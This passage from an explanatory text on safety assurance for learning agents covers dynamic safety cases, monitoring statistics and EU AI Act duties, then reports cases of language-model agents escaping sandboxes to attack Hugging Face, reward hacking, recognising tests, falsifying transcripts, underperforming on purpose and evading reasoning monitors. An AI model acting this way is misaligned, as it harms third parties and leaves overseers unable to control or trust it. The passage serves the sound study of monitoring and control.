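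The company needs a reason to believe that the new version is no worse before it can carry over more of the old record. Zhao and colleagues calculated how quickly the required mileage grows as that belief weakens. The CARLA experiment makes the belief harder to justify, because even strong evidence that the new agent is safer on its own doesn't show that the whole vehicle is safer. As a precaution, the company could release the update to 100 cars first. They would complete 30,000 drives in a month, enough to put an upper bound of one in 10,000 on the crash rate before the other 900 cars receive the update.

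An agent that never changes can also outgrow its record. If the 300,000 drives took place in summer, they provide little evidence about ice.

### Dynamic assurance cases

An ordinary assurance case doesn't show when its evidence is out of date. In 2015, Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed dynamic safety cases, which engineers keep up to date with data from operation. For each claim that could stop being true, the engineers choose a measurement, a limit, and a response if the measurement passes the limit. The table shows how this might work for the highway car.

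| Claim | Measurement in operation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes are as strong as the fallback assumes | Deceleration in every hard stop | Increase the alarm distance and service the car |
| The operational profile matches real use | Share of drives in heavy traffic | Recalculate the failure rate or restrict use |
| No more than 1% of drives raise an alarm | Share of drives with an alarm | Investigate the agent, the monitor and the sensors |
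| The agent and monitor have passed tests together | Software versions in each car | Return to the last tested pair |

Engineers who check a limit every day will eventually get a false warning by chance, even if nothing has changed. An anytime-valid test limits the probability of ever giving a false warning, however often they look. A simple version for the third claim starts with a score of 1 and, after each drive, multiplies it by 2 if there was an alarm and by $0.98/0.99$ if there wasn't. As long as the claim is true and the drives are independent, the score doesn't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in twenty. The score takes roughly 770 drives to reach 20 if the share of drives with an alarm rises to 2%, and about 170 if it rises to 4%.

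Software can also link the claims to the design. Stolz and colleagues connect models of the vehicle, the shield and the agent, so that when the recorded mass or braking force changes, the software detects that the shield is outdated and updates it. The agent is harder to handle because no particular weight in its network represents the brakes. The software can only compare the agent's performance with set limits and flag it for retraining if it falls short. Neither approach can detect a hazard that nobody thought to measure, so people still have to review the argument.

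### Duties after deployment

The European Union's AI Act requires some of this monitoring for systems it classifies as high-risk. Under the current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 72*, providers must actively collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime and use them to evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. They must also include a monitoring plan in the technical documentation. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance with a template for the plan. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, this guidance replaces a binding template, but providers must still have a plan.

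The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the dates from which the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include safety components in electricity supply, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. In general, a system already on the market by the date that applies to it is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The provision doesn't specify whether retraining a network counts as such a change.

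Article 72 would not apply to many of the vehicles and robots discussed so far. The Act leaves cars and aircraft largely to sector-specific laws, and the 2026 regulation did the same for machinery, including many industrial robots.

For systems that the Act does cover, a change that may affect compliance makes the system a new one that needs a new conformity assessment, under the European Commission's *Recital 128*. Changes to a system that continues to learn in use are exempt if the provider determined them in advance and the original assessment covered them. The CARLA results suggest that such an assessment should set limits for the agent and monitor together, because C5 would also have met any limit on the agent's own crash rate that C2 met.

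Article 72 requires providers to analyse interactions with other AI systems where relevant, which could include a learned monitor from another supplier. It doesn't mention reinforcement learning or explain how to retest an agent with its monitor. The 2026 regulation has a category for "AI systems that learn from their environment", but the category only defines which systems an assessment body is qualified to assess.

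In 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI and safety in road vehicles. Its clause on measures during operation covers field data, periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument, and the retraining, revalidation and re-approval of AI systems. The specification is not law, and the clause addresses AI systems in general, not reinforcement learning agents specifically. A manufacturer therefore still has to decide how many episodes an updated agent and its monitor must pass together before they return to the road.

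## Language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train these models as agents that write code, search the web and run programs. A grader, often another program, rewards the agent for completing a task. The agent's state is everything it has read and written so far, an action is its next piece of text or its next command, and an episode is one attempt at a task. Developers test these agents before release and monitor them in use, but several assumptions that work for a small control agent don't hold for them.

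| | Highway agent | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Possible actions | Five | Any text or command its tools accept |
| Recognising a violation | The simulator registers a collision | Someone must judge whether an action was authorised |
| Tests | Stay inside a simulator | May run on real computers that connect to others |
| Monitor's input | Q-values | The agent's written reasoning and its commands |
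| Updates | Engineers decide when to retrain | A supplier may change the model without notice |

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that classical safety cases rely on precise specifications and predictable behaviour. Developers discover many of a language model's capabilities only after training, and the model's behaviour varies with the wording of its instructions. Engineers can list everything the highway agent is able to do before they look for hazards, but nobody can write such a list for an agent that runs its own programs.

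The agent may also work against the safeguards. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) distinguish mistakes from misalignment in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's strategy. In a mistake, the system doesn't know its output will cause harm, whereas in misalignment it knowingly causes harm its developer didn't intend. They define "knowingly" broadly enough to include learned biases. They expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to work well against mistakes. For misalignment, they propose training the model to behave well and then adding monitoring and access controls that treat it as an untrusted insider.

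This makes joint failures of agent and monitor more worrying than in highway driving, because an agent that can predict what its monitor will miss could break the rules only in those cases.

### When the agent recognises a test

A test result applies to real use only if the agent behaves the same way during testing and in real use. A language model may recognize that it is being tested because the task description, the files or the output of its tools look artificial. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental training run.

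Suppose a model behaves safely in every test it recognises, whatever it would do in real use. If it recognises a share $w$ of the tests and breaks a rule in a share $f$ of the others, the tester measures

$$\hat f=(1-w)\,f$$

At $w=20.6\%$, the rate in real use is 1.26 times the measured rate. If the model passes 30,000 tests, only about 23,800 count as evidence, so the 95% upper limit on the rate in real use rises from one in 10,000 to about one in 7,900. At $w=90\%$, the rate in real use is ten times the measured rate.

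The correction at 20.6% is small, but it assumes that the recognised tests are a random selection. Tests for serious violations may be the hardest to stage convincingly, and if the model recognises nearly all of them, they provide almost no evidence about those violations. A model may also recognise a test without showing it, so the measured share could be too low.

Tests based on real work should look more natural than invented ones. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of its GPT-6 Astra model, describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from the company's internal use of Codex, its coding agent. In it, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. However, 54,000 tasks are too few to reveal much about a violation that occurs once in a million tasks.

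### A test that caused harm

Testing a language-model agent can cause harm outside the test, whereas a crash in the highway simulator injures nobody. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit security flaws. It ran them in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers meant to contain an agent's actions. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents escaped the sandboxes and broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. An internal research model drove most of the activity. OpenAI had left out some of the safeguards it uses in its released products so that it could measure what the models were able to do.

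Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated separately. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed during the attack. OpenAI also found that cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had rewarded it, so the attack was an example of reward hacking with consequences outside the test.

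The two reports differ on what the agents were mainly trying to do. OpenAI emphasises that the agents were looking for solutions online, while METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Keeping solutions off the internet would help with the search for solutions but not with attempts to study the scorer. METR's researchers had only six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 long transcripts.

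The zero-failure bound assumes that episodes are independent, but in this incident one agent's discovery changed what hundreds of others did. Testers also assume that their records are accurate, but METR found that agents had made small-scale falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

The agents probably behaved worse in this test than they would have in a released product. OpenAI later found that using ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. That is reassuring about the product, but a test without those protections needs stronger containment than the product does.

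### From an alarm to a stop

OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it was not running them on these evaluations. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that another security tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and that the staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. In terms of the residual-risk formula, the fallback failed after detection had succeeded.

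OpenAI has since changed what staff do when they are unsure whether an alarm is real. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If a critical security boundary has likely been breached, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

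According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI built a control system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of a command. The system is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so research projects don't each have to provide their own way of stopping. If every step from the first concern to the stop took the maximum time allowed, the whole process would take about an hour.

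In the July incident, an alert within an hour of the agents' escape would have been early enough to act on. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the incident through its expanded monitoring, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

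However, OpenAI acknowledges that it used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitor better at detecting this kind of behaviour. To the extent that the replayed system included those improvements, the result is like a test score on training data. A separate incident in September is better evidence. A model in training reached the internet through a configuration error, the monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This is still only one incident, and OpenAI might have no record of any that the monitor missed. The alert would also have come too late to stop an agent that could do serious damage in ten minutes.

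### Monitors that read the agent's reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they act. A monitor that reads these steps can raise an alarm before an agent cheats if the agent writes that it plans to. SMARLA's Q-values can be used in a similar way, but they show only how much reward the agent expects, while written reasoning can show what it intends to do.

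According to Business Today, OpenAI monitors its models in stages. Classifiers first look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. Other models then examine its reasoning and commands, and AI investigators can review the full record and decide whether a person needs to step in.

Monitoring an agent's reasoning works only if the reasoning stays informative. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI stated in its September overview that Astra is less monitorable than Sol, and the model card calls the decrease "substantial" (quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*). Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. In tests that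 pushed it to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them during sabotage tasks.

OpenAI says these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It found no evidence that Astra conceals complex reasoning, so it expects evasion to be mostly limited to tasks that need little complex reasoning. It also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall.

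In the CARLA experiment, the version of the driving agent that crashed least on its own was not the safest once it had a monitor. A safer language model with a weaker monitor could present the same problem. In a hypothetical example, the older model commits 100 violations in a million tasks and its monitor catches 90. The newer model commits 75, and the monitor catches 45. The number of flags has halved, but undetected violations have tripled, from 10 to 30. Flags on the 54,000 coding tasks could be misleading in the same way, to the extent that they depended on the model's reasoning. OpenAI's other evaluations suggest that Astra's behaviour probably improved, but the number of flags doesn't show by how much.

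According to Gizmodo, OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper warning that this could happen, which called the monitoring of reasoning valuable but "fragile". Some outside experts worry more about future models than about Astra, Fortune (2026) reports. They are concerned about looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing anything. They fear that OpenAI's use of this design will encourage other companies to take it further, until nobody can read a model's reasoning at all.

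### Using one method for training, testing and monitoring

A developer might try to improve an agent by penalising it whenever the monitor flags its behaviour. Shah and colleagues warn that this could teach the agent to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it, and suggest that developers may want to avoid using the monitor as a training signal. OpenAI's proposals for safer training include a similar rule that automated graders should not have access to a model's reasoning.

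Under this reasoning, developers seem free to use the same method for testing before release and monitoring afterwards, because a test doesn't change the agent. Sharing a method lets them learn before release how often the monitor raises false alarms, and compare its alarms in testing directly with those in use.

But testing and monitoring with the same method is open to a serious objection, because both have the same blind spots. Once the developer has corrected the violations that the method detects in testing, the monitor is likely to miss the rest, as in the earlier example where testing and monitoring caught the same 40 highway crashes.

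Testing can also become a form of training. If a developer tests twenty versions of a model and releases the one that raises the fewest alarms, the developer may be choosing the version whose misbehaviour the monitor is least able to detect. This can happen even if the developer never penalises an individual action.

Sharing is therefore reasonable only if some tests don't depend on the monitor. For example, a separate team could set up violations, so that it already knows the correct labels, and count how many the monitor misses. For misuse, Shah and colleagues similarly recommend that the people who attack the safeguards work independently of those who build them, to reduce the risk of shared blind spots. The same argument applies to misaligned agents.

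### Stopping a release and a training run

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of results from its internal tests. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to continue without permission or use outside tools when this might be unsafe. Uesato and colleagues also found that the later version was not safer when they compared Humanoid agents.

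The company hopes to train the same base model further and use it in future releases, each of which will need fresh tests.

Monitoring also led OpenAI to pause training and evaluation of its most capable models after the model in training reached the internet on 20 September. IT之家 reports that the pause lasted 11 days. GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of the paused models, so the two decisions were separate.

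On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three parts:

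- Alignment training: remove tasks that reward cheating, penalise attempts to exploit the test environment, and block progress if a model recognises tests too often.
- Containment: let models from the training run attack the sandboxes so that engineers can find and close gaps.
- Monitoring: watch for misaligned actions as they happen, alert a person, and store transcripts where agents can't alter them.

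Several of these measures respond directly to the Hugging Face incident. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers should each be able to veto a run, and that training should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time. The automatic pause would not have helped on 27 June, because staff did respond to that alert but made the wrong decision. The rule that staff must pause training unless they can rule out a real problem addresses that failure better.

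The proposal covers training and leaves deployment to other procedures. In November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. During training, it gives frontier models no live internet access and relies mainly on containment and monitoring. A model's alignment becomes more important as it gains access to real systems. OpenAI's managers and safety advisers carry out the reviews, overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so an outside assessor would still need to see the evidence behind the reviews.

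OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, calls for safety standards that all developers would have to meet before their models pass certain levels of capability. It proposes basing the first threshold on monitorability, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. To apply such a threshold, developers would need examples of misbehaviour to test the monitor on. If most of those examples come from models told to misbehave, the monitor's score may not apply to a model that misbehaves without being told to.
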